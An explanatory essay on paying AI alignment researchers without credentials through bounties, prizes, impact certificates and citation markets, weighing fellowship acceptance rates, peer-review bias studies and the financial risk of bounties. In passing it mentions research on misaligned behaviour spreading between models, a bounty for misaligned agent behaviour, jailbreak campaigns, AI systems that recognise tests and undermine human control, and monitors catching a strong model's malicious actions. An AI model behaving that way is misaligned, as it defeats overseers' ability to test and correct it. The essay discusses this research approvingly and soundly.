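# Paying for AI alignment research by results: bounties, prizes, impact certificates and citation markets for researchers without credentials

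## What is an outside researcher, and how can research be paid for by result?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and of how to notice when they do not. Most of it is experimental. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a guide from May 2026, estimates that more than 80% of full-time researchers in AI safety do hands-on experiments, mostly on language models, while the rest do something closer to mathematics. One branch, interpretability, studies what happens inside a trained model. Other researchers build "model organisms", models with a deliberately induced fault, to see how such faults arise. Research fellows at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a model that preferred owls could pass on this preference to a second model trained only on sequences of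 numbers from the first, so long as both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way.

A project like that takes months and a good deal of computing. Anthropic's fellows work for four months with about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS (short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, pays its winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month and allows those on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. Computing can therefore cost more than twice as much as the fellow's pay. These are upper limits at well-funded programmes, and someone studying a small open model on a home computer will spend far less.

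Feedback from experienced researchers is harder to buy, and without it a beginner can lose weeks on an idea that they would recognise as a dead end. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, one of the host groups. For a cohort of 120 fellows, each meeting a mentor individually for ten to twelve weeks, even the minimum takes 1,200 to 1,440 hours of senior researchers' time.

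An outside, or "uncredentialed", researcher is someone who does alignment research, or is trying to, without a relevant doctorate, a publication record or an institutional post. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that only 28% of applicants to the cohort before summer 2026 had a doctoral level of education. Some cases are borderline. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a fellow who was admitted for autumn 2026 with no machine learning on their résumé, but who had already had a mathematics paper accepted by a journal.

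### Jobs, grants and fellowships

The most direct way into the field is a job, but few applicants get one. Ryan Kidd, one of the directors of MATS, estimates that it hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles, and he expects roles that need specialist safety skills to be more selective. Some salaried posts are for people who already have their own research plan. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a MATS residency that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and takes at most 30 people annually.

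Grants are the second route, and the large ones tend to suit organisations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients, an average of more than $450,000 each, including Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology. Individuals can apply for smaller career-transition grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving or from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. The *Roadmap* estimates that the median move into the field takes a year or more, so the money has to last that long.

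Most newcomers aim for a mentored fellowship, which combines a stipend, computing resources and regular advice. Anthropic's began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. It doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or earlier machine learning experience. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April, to run from September to the following February. These places are still not easy to get. The *Roadmap* suggests, based on anecdotal evidence, that the median person on a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading conference or something equivalent.

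In a discussion headed *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a commenter from MATS said its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the 2025 application. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the most recent exact count, for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a screen by a language model, 804 remained after scoring against set criteria, 189 made mentors' ranked lists, and 126 (5.7%) received offers.

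Other selective programmes have acceptance rates in the same range or lower. The *Roadmap* reports that Anthropic's autumn 2025 round took 32 fellows from over 2,000 applications, or at most 1.6%. Pivotal, another fellowship, estimates its own rate at 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that a ten-person fellowship in Cape Town accepted about one in a hundred applicants. SPAR, which is part-time, remote and unpaid, took roughly 20% of those who applied to three to five of its projects in autumn 2025.

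These figures don't measure a person's chance of ever getting in, because the same people apply to several programmes and reapply the next year. MATS encourages this and routinely accepts people who have applied many times. The autumn 2026 fellow with the mathematics paper had earlier failed to get into two other fellowships, and eight of the nine MATS research groups on the application rejected that fellow. The whole attempt took 35 to 40 hours.

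### Mentors' time as the limit

In late 2025, Boyd Kane, who was about to start a MATS fellowship, discussed these numbers in "AI Safety Has a Scaling Problem", a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. The post combined two ideas that recur in the debate on paying by result: bounties for open research questions, and a citation market to judge whether the answers were good.

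Kane thought a 5% acceptance rate was sensible if only 5% of applicants could do useful work, but wasteful if many more could. Kane believed many more could, partly because mentors had publicly remarked on how strong their applicants were, and attributed the low rates to a shortage of mentors' time. Each additional fellow needs regular individual attention from a mentor, so more money does not readily create more places. *Industrializing a small field*, a 2026 essay on the same forum, summarises this as fellowships rejecting over 95% of *qualified* applicants, a much stronger claim than Kane's argument requires.

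The summer 2026 figures from MATS show that capable people were left without a place. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked, 63 went on a waiting list, one for every two who received an offer. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post based on rejection letters from some 20 organisations, calls such people "near misses", meaning that they would have fitted well had there been room. Nobody knows how many more there are further down the list. MATS (2026) found that, among the people it admitted, the information in applications explained at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. There are no comparable ratings for the people it turned away.

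The claim about mentors is shakier. MATS's *Summer 2025* page records 115 applications to mentor a cohort that used 57 mentors, and the MATS commenter put the acceptance rate for mentors at 27% for winter 2026, down from 100% in summer 2022. There is evidently no shortage of people willing to mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* page shows 100 mentors, up 75% from 57 the summer before, but 120 fellows, up only 22% from 98. If the number of mentors alone had limited the intake, the number of fellows should have grown faster. A narrower version of Kane's point seems more defensible, that programmes are short of hours from researchers they trust to supervise well, and that adding mentors does not necessarily add many of those hours.

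Kane also supposed that among existing programmes, more signal means less throughput. Signal is how much an employer can learn from the fact that someone completed the programme, and throughput is how many people complete it in a year. MATS and direct hiring by safety-focused laboratories are high on signal, while bootcamps and online courses are high on throughput. BlueDot's courses last under a week and are easy to get into, and the certificate mostly helps with admission to the next programme up.

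On this view, bounties would fill a gap in the middle of the frontier. Anyone could attempt a question, and a good answer would be strong evidence of ability. Money would then replace mentors as the limiting resource, unless judging the answers took up the same experts' time, as one mentor objected.

### Paying before and paying after

Suppose a sponsor has $20,000 to fund research on a question in interpretability. An openly available language model tends to agree with users who are plainly wrong, and the sponsor wants to know which of its internal components produce that agreement and whether switching them off stops it.

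The sponsor could pick a promising researcher and pay for three months' work. That is push funding: money that arrives before the work is done, as a grant, stipend or salary. If the project fails, the sponsor has lost the $20,000. With pull funding the sponsor pays only once a result exists, and the loss from a failed attempt falls on the researcher instead. At the MATS rate, three months' living costs are $19,200, so even a successful researcher would come out only $800 ahead, before paying for any computing. (Usage varies; *Industrializing a small field* has the two words the other way round, with bounties as "push".)

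In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues for pull funding, which pays for results after the work is done, so funders don't have to guess who will succeed. Applicants know things about their own abilities that they cannot credibly show, and it is often very hard to predict who will make a breakthrough. Delaney concedes that some people are too poor or too cautious to work for months on the chance of a prize, and suggests combining pull funding with upfront funding.

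The simplest form of pull funding is a research bounty. Our sponsor publishes the question, states the conditions an answer must meet, and promises $20,000 for an answer that meets them. The sponsor keeps the money until it accepts an answer.

In a prize contest, judges or a scoring rule rank the entries received by a deadline. The sponsor might give $12,000 to the best entry on the agreeable model and $8,000 to the runner-up. The best entry may still leave part of the question unanswered, since a ranking only compares the entries with one another.

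With a retroactive prize, the sponsor waits a year or two, then reviews published work and gives the $20,000 to whoever turned out to have explained the model's behaviour. The winner may never have heard of the prize before winning, so it may not have paid for counterfactual work, meaning work that nobody would have done without the payment or the prospect of it. Delaney notes that even an ordinary prize may not have caused the work that wins it. The doubt is larger with a retroactive prize, unless researchers had reason to expect the award.

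An impact certificate is a tradable share in the credit for a project, which a researcher can sell to raise money before a retroactive funder pays. Say an investor pays the researcher $4,000 at the outset for half the certificate, and a funder later buys the whole certificate for $20,000. The investor receives $10,000. The researcher ends up with $14,000, which is $6,000 less than if they had kept the whole certificate, but they had money for rent when they needed it. If no funder appears, the investor loses the $4,000. An impact market is where investors buy these certificates, hoping to sell them to a retroactive funder.

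Kane's other suggestion, the citation market, is a prediction market on whether a paper answering the question will reach a set number of citations by a set date. If one does, holders of YES collect. The sponsor bets on NO and the researcher buys YES shortly before publishing, so the researcher is paid from the sponsor's lost bet if the paper reaches the target.

### Four tests

These arrangements can be compared by who gets in, who carries the financial risk, how long feedback takes, and how the quality of the work is checked. A fellowship is the natural baseline. It turns away most applicants, but it pays those it accepts whether or not their experiments work, gives them weekly contact with a mentor, and has someone look at the research while there is still time to fix it. Pull funding can drop the entrance requirement, but it then has to replace the missing income and advice or do without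 them.

It also needs somebody to judge work by strangers. The expert time needed to do this, called the verification cost, depends a lot on the subject. Delaney points out that checking a mathematical proof is far easier than finding one, whereas judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with it. Checking an answer to the question about the agreeable model falls somewhere in between. Another researcher can switch off the same components and see whether the model still gives in to the user. Deciding whether those components explain the behaviour in general, or matter only in the examples the author tried, would take much longer.

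## Do credentials and networks keep good researchers out?

Paying outside researchers by result makes most sense if the usual ways of choosing people miss good ones. That argument assumes that reviewers favour names they know, that research suffers because they pass over better people, and that an open competition would find those people. There is good evidence from other fields for the first assumption, but much less for the other two.

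### One paper under different names

In the cleanest experiment, *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) invited 3,299 researchers to review the same finance manuscript for a journal. The manuscript's two authors both worked at Chapman University: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither. The main comparison uses 313 reports from people who had agreed to review the paper before they saw any name.

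| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers recommending rejection | Reviewers recommending acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

The rejection rate was 17 percentage points higher under Inoua's name than under anonymity, and about 26 points lower under Smith's. The advantage of fame was therefore larger than the penalty for obscurity, but both hurt an unknown author competing for a limited number of places.

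In ordinary review, the invitation often names the author. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to read it were milder than those who found out later. With the first group included, Inoua's disadvantage against full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. Of the researchers who replied, 28.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Inoua, against 38.5% when it named Smith. These results come from one paper at one journal, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other fields.

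In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. One could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. After adjusting for the double-blind reviewers' scores, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive single-blind review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. If an unknown author's paper had a 30% chance of a positive review, an equally good paper with a famous author would have a 41% chance, and one from a top company 47%.

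These multipliers may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that the analysis can find bias where there is none. It uses the blind reviewers' average score as the measure of a paper's quality, but two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly (correlation 0.38). If papers from top universities really are better on average, a rough score captures only part of that difference, and the analysis counts the rest as bias toward the university's name. In simulations with no bias, the test could report bias half the time or more, when its false alarm rate should have been below 5%. Stelmakh and colleagues did not try to settle whether the conference's reviewers were biased. The Nobel experiment avoids the problem because every reviewer read the same paper.

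An older study by Peters and Ceci does not prove prestige bias, though it is often taken as proof. They resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names from obscure, invented institutions. Editors and reviewers spotted three of the resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But the study had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their real names, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, put some papers through two parallel committees, the results implied that only 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the process were repeated.

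Some evidence points the other way. The economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review between 1987 and 1989. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Some of them presumably worked at well-regarded central banks and research institutes, so they may have had little in common with someone running experiments at home. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* also found that authors' country and institution had little effect.

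Most of the other evidence from computer science, the nearest field to alignment, is observational. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites a study that found a bias towards authors from top-ranked institutions at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. After adjusting for a conference's size, age and reputation, it found that newcomers had a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers saw authors' names than at those where names were hidden. Conferences choose their own reviewing rules, so some other difference between them could explain this.

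### Winning one grant helps with the next

A small early advantage can also grow over a career. Scientists who are already well known get a disproportionate share of the credit for new work, which makes them even better known. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968.

It is hard to tell how much an early win helps researchers win again, because good researchers tend to keep winning anyway. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) avoids this problem by using a Dutch scheme that gives €250,000 grants to people with recent doctorates. The funder ranks applicants by score and funds those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below it had nearly identical scores, so luck largely decided who won.

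Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Over eight years, excluding the first grant, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000.

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. Dividing the share who won a mid-career grant by the share who applied gives a success rate of about 25% for losers and 44% for winners. If losers had applied as often as winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. The rest of the gap could be favouritism towards previous winners, but the first grant may also have given them time to write a better proposal.

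In a larger study, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across 14 programmes in Europe and North America and found a much smaller effect. Among applicants near the cut-off, 20% of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 18% of those who missed out. The Research on Research Institute's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, attributes the effect largely to previous winners applying more often, rather than to reviewers favouring them.

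Two studies suggest that an unlucky rejection hurts the researcher considerably but does little measurable harm to science. Bol and colleagues found that applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off went on to publish about as much, and be cited about as often, as those who narrowly made it. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 people who had reached the last stage of early-career competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council. The winners raised more money afterwards but had no significant overall advantage in publications or citations, although women who won were cited more than women who lost.

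That may not hold for outside researchers. Myers (2024) notes in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* that grant applicants tend to publish ideas related to their applications whether or not they get the money. An academic with a salary and a laboratory can do that, but someone who goes back to an unrelated job after a rejection may drop the project. Each mistaken rejection could therefore do more damage in alignment than these studies suggest, though nobody seems to have measured this.

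### Why a funder might trust a reputation

Reviewers who know a field well are more likely to know the applicants and to recognise good work. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li tried to separate these effects using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To estimate the quality of rejected applications, Li matched their titles to papers that the same applicants published soon afterwards.

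Well-regarded scientists tend to be cited by more reviewers, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness to the reviewers with quality. Li made use of the greater influence that permanent committee members have over temporary ones with similar scientific qualifications. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Reviewers favoured their own area. Each extra permanent member among the reviewers who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

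Close reviewers also judged applications better, as strong applications gained more from having one than weak applications did. Li estimated that ignoring connections between reviewers and applicants would lower the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%, measured by later publications and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly" outweigh the costs of bias.

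Nobody can have cited an outside researcher who has published nothing, so such an applicant gets no favouritism and a less accurate assessment. Some outsiders may never apply. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a field that looks like a club can put people off entering it at all, and an analysis of applications would miss them.

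Reputation becomes more useful to a funder as applications get easier to fake. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 50 of them could do the work well. Suppose also that, with help from a language model, 80% of the able applicants and 40% of the others send in a convincing proposal. Only 40 of the 420 convincing proposals then come from able applicants, so a funder who picks among them at random will choose an able applicant less than one time in ten.

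Now suppose that 40% of the able applicants have a recommendation from a researcher whom the funder trusts, but only 2% of the others do. Then 20 of the 39 recommended applicants are able, so a funder who picks from this group will be right about half the time. With money for only 20 grants, the funder clearly does better by relying on recommendations than by ignoring them, but this policy misses 30 of the 50 able applicants. These numbers are invented, but they show that a funder can behave sensibly and still turn away most of the good people. A cheap test that could identify the 30 it misses would be valuable.

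This reasoning is weaker once the work is finished, because a reviewer can then read it. Reputation could still add some information, since blind reviewers agree so little with one another, but that probably doesn't justify a gap as wide as the one between Smith and Inoua.

### Few people decide on alignment grants

No alignment funder appears to publish the share of its grantees who came from outside the field. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* says that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on catastrophic risks, has paid for many career changes, but it does not give the number or report how the people fared. Anthropic's fellowship does not require a doctorate, so a lack of formal credentials is evidently not an absolute bar. A recommendation or a public track record may matter more.

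AI safety grantmaking has the conditions for personal networks to influence who gets funded. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world do this work and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Part of their job is headhunting, and they can only headhunt people they have heard of or can find through someone else.

Most of the money also comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. It provided over 70% of the 2025 funding listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants totaling $400 million, an average of nearly $1.8 million, while Manifund, an online platform for smaller grants, made 234 averaging about $26,000. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund together account for less than 2% of the listed total. Coefficient Giving also supports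 individuals who are changing careers, so outside researchers aren't limited to the smaller funders, but if a few grantmakers there are unconvinced, there isn't much money to apply for elsewhere.

Concentration alone doesn't prove favouritism. Researchers in other fields have measured the effect of personal ties. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* cites Swedish medical grants, where success rates were about 15% higher for applicants who had a personal affiliation with committee members. There is no comparable figure for AI safety.

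Some funders are trying to reach researchers outside their usual networks. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund defends giving budgets to part-time grantmakers, which widens the pool of contacts but still relies on them. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a platform where reviewers build public track records, which would at least let outsiders see whose judgement turned out well. The platform starts with a $1 million round of small grants, with decisions within weeks.

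### What a 5% acceptance rate can show

Kane's argument for bounties began from fellowship acceptance rates. A commenter on the post objected that low rates make it seem that fellowships reject more talent than they do, borrowing an argument about hiring. An employer who picks the best of 200 applicants has not found the top 0.5% of the profession, because good candidates apply to a few places and get in, while weak ones keep applying everywhere.

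An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether fellowships are turning away strong candidates. For example, five fellowships with 20 places each might draw on a pool of 100 strong candidates and 400 weak ones. The strong candidates spread evenly across the fellowships, and each gets into the first one they try. The weak ones apply to all five. Each fellowship then accepts 20 of 420 applications, or 4.8%, and every strong candidate gets a place. The same rate could come from a pool in which half the applicants were strong, and many of them would then be left without a place.

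Kane accepted that this pattern is common in hiring, but replied that the mentors' praise for their applicants would be odd if most of the pool were weak candidates reapplying. The praise is reasonable evidence, but mentors choose from a pool that earlier screening has already reduced, by almost two-thirds at MATS, so we can infer something from it about the strongest applicants but very little about the rest.

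MATS's waiting list supports a modest version of Kane's claim, that fellowships have more capable applicants than places. Some people on the list may have gone to other fellowships, as the commenter's argument would predict. But MATS routinely accepts repeat applicants, so the assumption that good people get in straight away looks wrong for this field. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that most applicants whom fellowships reject are qualified.

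### Would open competition find them?

A bounty or contest that anyone can enter removes the need for a recommendation, but somebody still has to judge the entries. If the judges see names, they can still favor people who are already known.

Hiding authors' names should help somewhat. In the Nobel experiment, it cut the unknown author's rejection rate from 65% to 48%, at least among reviewers who had not chosen to read that author's work. But Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research in which anonymity reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped and made reviewers disagree more. Some of the lost agreement may have come only from reviewers' shared regard for famous names, in which case losing it does no harm.

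Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small field where people post work in progress on public forums. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. Judges who know the field could presumably make similar guesses. Famous researchers may therefore keep much of their advantage under anonymous judging, even if it removes the penalty for being unknown.

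Most of the narrow losers in the Dutch scheme never applied for the next grant, though their scores were nearly the same as the winners'. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost a funder almost nothing. An open contest with no feedback could discourage able people from entering again, just as a fellowship rejection does.

Fair judging takes a lot of expert time. Tomkins and colleagues calculate that averaging the scores of four blind reviewers, instead of relying on one, raises reliability from 0.38 to 0.63, and that using six raises it to 0.71. If six judges each spent two hours on each of 100 entries, they would spend 1,200 hours in total, as much as the minimum individual mentoring time for a MATS cohort of 120 fellows.

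## How does a research bounty work, and who can afford to try for one?

In a research bounty, a researcher can describe what they want to know and what would count as an answer, and a separate sponsor can offer the money. Anyone may submit a paper, a proof or a program. An expert, often the researcher who asked the question, decides whether to accept it, and the sponsor pays if they do.

Kane pictured a public website of such questions and hoped it would also help newcomers choose what to work on. Kane had left some research ideas alone for fear that they were dead ends for reasons a newcomer couldn't see. Papers often close with suggestions for future work, but making one takes no commitment. If Anthropic offered $10,000 for an answer to a question, a beginner would have a much better reason to spend months on it. Even then, a sponsor can vouch only that an answer would be useful, not that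 a beginner will be able to find it.

Kane expected a good answer to provide evidence of ability. That evidence would count most if the winner applied to work with the researcher who had asked the question, but it helps only people who succeed. Everyone who completes a fellowship can put it on a CV, whereas a failed bounty attempt is worth little to an employer unless the person who made it publishes the work anyway.

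### Existing bounties

Kane borrowed the idea from software, where companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for a security flaw, according to DIGIT, and has added a programme for safety flaws in products that act on a user's behalf, such as its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, but the company runs private campaigns for some of them. One campaign offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all five of its biosecurity questions, and took applications only from people with experience in biosecurity, security or testing AI systems for weaknesses.

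Some companies use bounties to hire. Tiny corp maintains tinygrad, an open-source library for building neural networks, and offers cash for particular improvements to it. Its founder, geohot, called job interviews obsolete in *the tiny corp raised 5M* (2023) and said that submitting good code was the only way to get hired. geohot still described hiring this way in *Five years of tinygrad* (December 2025). On its website, tiny corp invites would-be engineers to try paid bounties to judge whether they fit the job. For operations and hardware jobs, it considers only people who have contributed to the library.

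Prime Intellect, which trains openly available models, pays for "environments", tasks with automatic scoring that developers use to train or test a model. According to the company's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025), anyone can attempt bounties worth $100 to $500, but only applicants it has approved can attempt those worth $1,000 to $5,000 or more. Bounties and a residency together brought in over 400 environments in two months. Under the *prime environments PR guidelines*, contributors earn the money only when the company merges their code into its collection.

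METR, which measures what AI agents can do, ran a similar programme closer to AI safety to collect tasks for testing agents. It offered at least $300 for every hour that a professional would need to complete a task, so a ten-hour task would earn about $3,000, or $4,500 with the maximum bonus. The payment didn't depend on how long the task took to build, so someone who spent 40 hours building a ten-hour task would earn only $75 an hour at the basic rate.

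METR paid more than $100,000 and offered to fast-track promising contributors who applied for jobs. It warned that it might be unable to pay some people, such as those in the US on visas that don't permit paid work. METR has since paused the programme indefinitely. It explained in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that the best agents had nearly outgrown its existing tasks, so it evidently still has a use for new ones.

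For five weeks in August and September 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit group, ran a bounty for examples of misalignment, in which AI agents pursue goals that their users hadn't intended. In an advance notice, *Expression of Interest, AI Misalignment Bounty*, it offered up to $1,000 for each example and said it would reproduce the behaviour before paying. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards, a success rate of 3%. This is lower than the 5.7% of applicants who got an offer from MATS for summer 2026, although preparing an example takes far less work than a research project. Even if all nine winners got the maximum, the average payment per submission was about $30.

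There are few bounties for alignment research itself. In May 2026, LessWrong's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* listed 12 posts. Eight were from 2020 to 2022, including one that offered $5,000 for ending malaria.

A more serious entry on the list offered $500 for answering a question in the theory of how different minds might come to share the same concepts. It accompanied another $500 bounty, which John Wentworth and David Lorell posted in April 2025. They study "natural latents", variables that capture what two sets of data have in common. Some natural latents include random noise, and they wanted a proof that wherever a noisy one exists, there is also a nearly noise-free one that does almost as well.

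They then spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves. They presented a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025 and closed the bounty. One step turned out to be wrong, and they couldn't repair it. Other researchers described a failed attempt of their own in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* in January 2026 and guessed that an automated prover might succeed within a year or two. Seven months later, Lorell published a proof written with the help of language models and checked step by step by a computer.

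The $500 was a token payment, about a hundredth of the $51,200 that two people would earn in four months at the MATS rate. Prime Intellect's and METR's bounties were more realistic, but they paid for jobs that someone could finish in days or weeks, perhaps in their spare time. None of these programmes shows whether people would work for months on the chance of a large payment.

### Questions that suit a bounty

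A question suits a bounty if its terms are precise, a judge can check an answer with little effort, and the answer would matter to somebody. It's hard to find alignment questions that meet all three conditions.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found one that comes close. ARC wants to know whether a very capable AI system would ever behave dangerously. Tests may not reveal this, since the system might recognise that it is being tested, so ARC hopes to work out a network's behaviour from its internal structure instead. Its current question is a much simpler version of this problem, which is how to estimate the average output of a small neural network with random weights, given random inputs and a fixed limit on computation.

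A judge can run a submitted program on new networks and measure its error without needing to know who wrote it or how. ARC is paying for such programs through a contest, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the total prize money above $150,000. A sponsor could instead offer a bounty, promising a fixed sum to the first program whose error falls below a stated level. The main weakness is that the results may not matter, because ARC is betting that methods for random networks will lead to methods for trained ones, and they may not.

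ARC's long-term question is "Are there unusual situations in which the system would undermine human control?" This would make a poor bounty because it could hardly ever pay for work suggesting that the answer is no, however good the work. Someone who thinks the answer is yes can submit a situation for a judge to try to reproduce, as in Palisade's bounty and in bug bounties. But someone who thinks the answer is no can only report that they searched and found nothing, which might mean that the system is safe or that they didn't search well.

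Delaney is pessimistic about writing detailed criteria for a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, but is more hopeful about AI control, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. For example, a sponsor could ask for a supervisor, built from a weak model, that catches at least a set share of a strong model's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget.

Precise terms can also attract the wrong answers. The sponsor of the question about the agreeable model, for example, might promise $20,000 to anyone who names a few components that can be switched off to halve the model's agreement with mistaken users on a hidden set of conversations, without making it less accurate elsewhere. Entries would be easy to check, but the prize could go to somebody who found the components by trial and error and had no idea why switching them off worked. Asking for an explanation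 as well would make entries harder to check.

In *Bounties Damage Open Source Projects* (2023), Andrew Kelley and Loris Cro, who help run the Zig programming language, see the same fault in coding bounties. They complain that a solution only has to pass a set of tests, so bounties favour haste over careful thought. A software project can protect itself to some extent by keeping submissions small. In its guidelines for *tinygrad*, tiny corp warns contributors that it won't review code that looks complex or adds a lot of lines. A sponsor of research can't easily do this, since a good answer may well be long.

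Even a mathematical question can leave room for dispute. Wentworth and Lorell said that the noise-free variable could have an error two or three times as large as the noisy one's, and that they would use their judgement if the factor was much larger. The proof Lorell published in 2026 gave a factor of 1,771, which later work reduced to 96. The sponsors still had to decide whether 1,771 was good enough, because the computer could confirm only that the proof was correct. An outsider would want to know what factor they would accept before spending months on a proof.

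### Nine months' work for £60,000

One commenter on Kane's post wanted to do more alignment research but had no funding. With a grant of £40,000 a year, the commenter could justify spending nine months on a question that would probably earn a £20,000 bounty. Without the grant, even a probable £60,000 bounty wouldn't be enough, because the commenter would be broke if the attempt failed or somebody else published first.

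Nine months of that grant comes to £30,000. The researcher's average pay under each arrangement depends on the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning the bounty | £60,000 bounty alone | £30,000 grant plus £20,000 bounty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | £15,000 | £35,000 |
| 50% | £30,000 | £40,000 |
| 75% | £45,000 | £45,000 |
| 90% | £54,000 | £48,000 |

At a 75% chance of success, the two arrangements pay the same on average, and at higher odds the large bounty pays more. But even at 75%, the large bounty pays nothing for nine months' work one time in four, while the researcher with the grant always gets at least £30,000.

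The most basic problem is having enough money to live on until the bounty could pay. Suppose living costs are £2,000 a month, or £18,000 over the nine months. Someone with £5,000 in savings runs out in the third month. A good chance of winning helps them only if somebody will lend them money because of it.

Someone with £20,000 could last the nine months, but would have only £2,000 left if they failed. If they won they would have £62,000, and with the grant and no bounty at all they would have £32,000. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's money is worth the same to them, so that going from £2,000 to £4,000 matters as much as going from £30,000 to £60,000. On this assumption the person should choose the £60,000 bounty over the plain grant only if their chance of winning, p, satisfies

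p × ln(62,000) + (1 − p) × ln(2,000) > ln(32,000),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This requires a chance above 81%. Somebody who started with £200,000 and had the same living costs would need only 54%, and somebody who cared purely about average pay would need 50%.

Raising the bounty is an expensive way to solve this. At a 50% chance of winning, a bounty of about £65,000 would tempt the person with £200,000 away from the grant, but the person with £20,000 would need £510,000. The formula exaggerates the danger for someone who could return to a well-paid job the following month, but people with less money surely do need a larger bounty. A large bounty open to everyone will mostly draw people who have savings or someone else's income to live on, and many capable outside researchers have neither.

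The commenter preferred to pair a grant with a smaller bounty. At a 50% chance of success, this costs the sponsor £40,000 on average, compared with £30,000 for the large bounty alone, and the sponsor loses £30,000 on each failure. As the commenter recognised, somebody also has to choose who gets the grant. Bounties were supposed to avoid that selection, but the sponsor could still leave the bounty open to people who didn't get the grant. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a fund that does something like this for research on AI systems that accept human correction. It makes grants and also planned at least $100,000 in prizes for work done in 2026, with no application needed.

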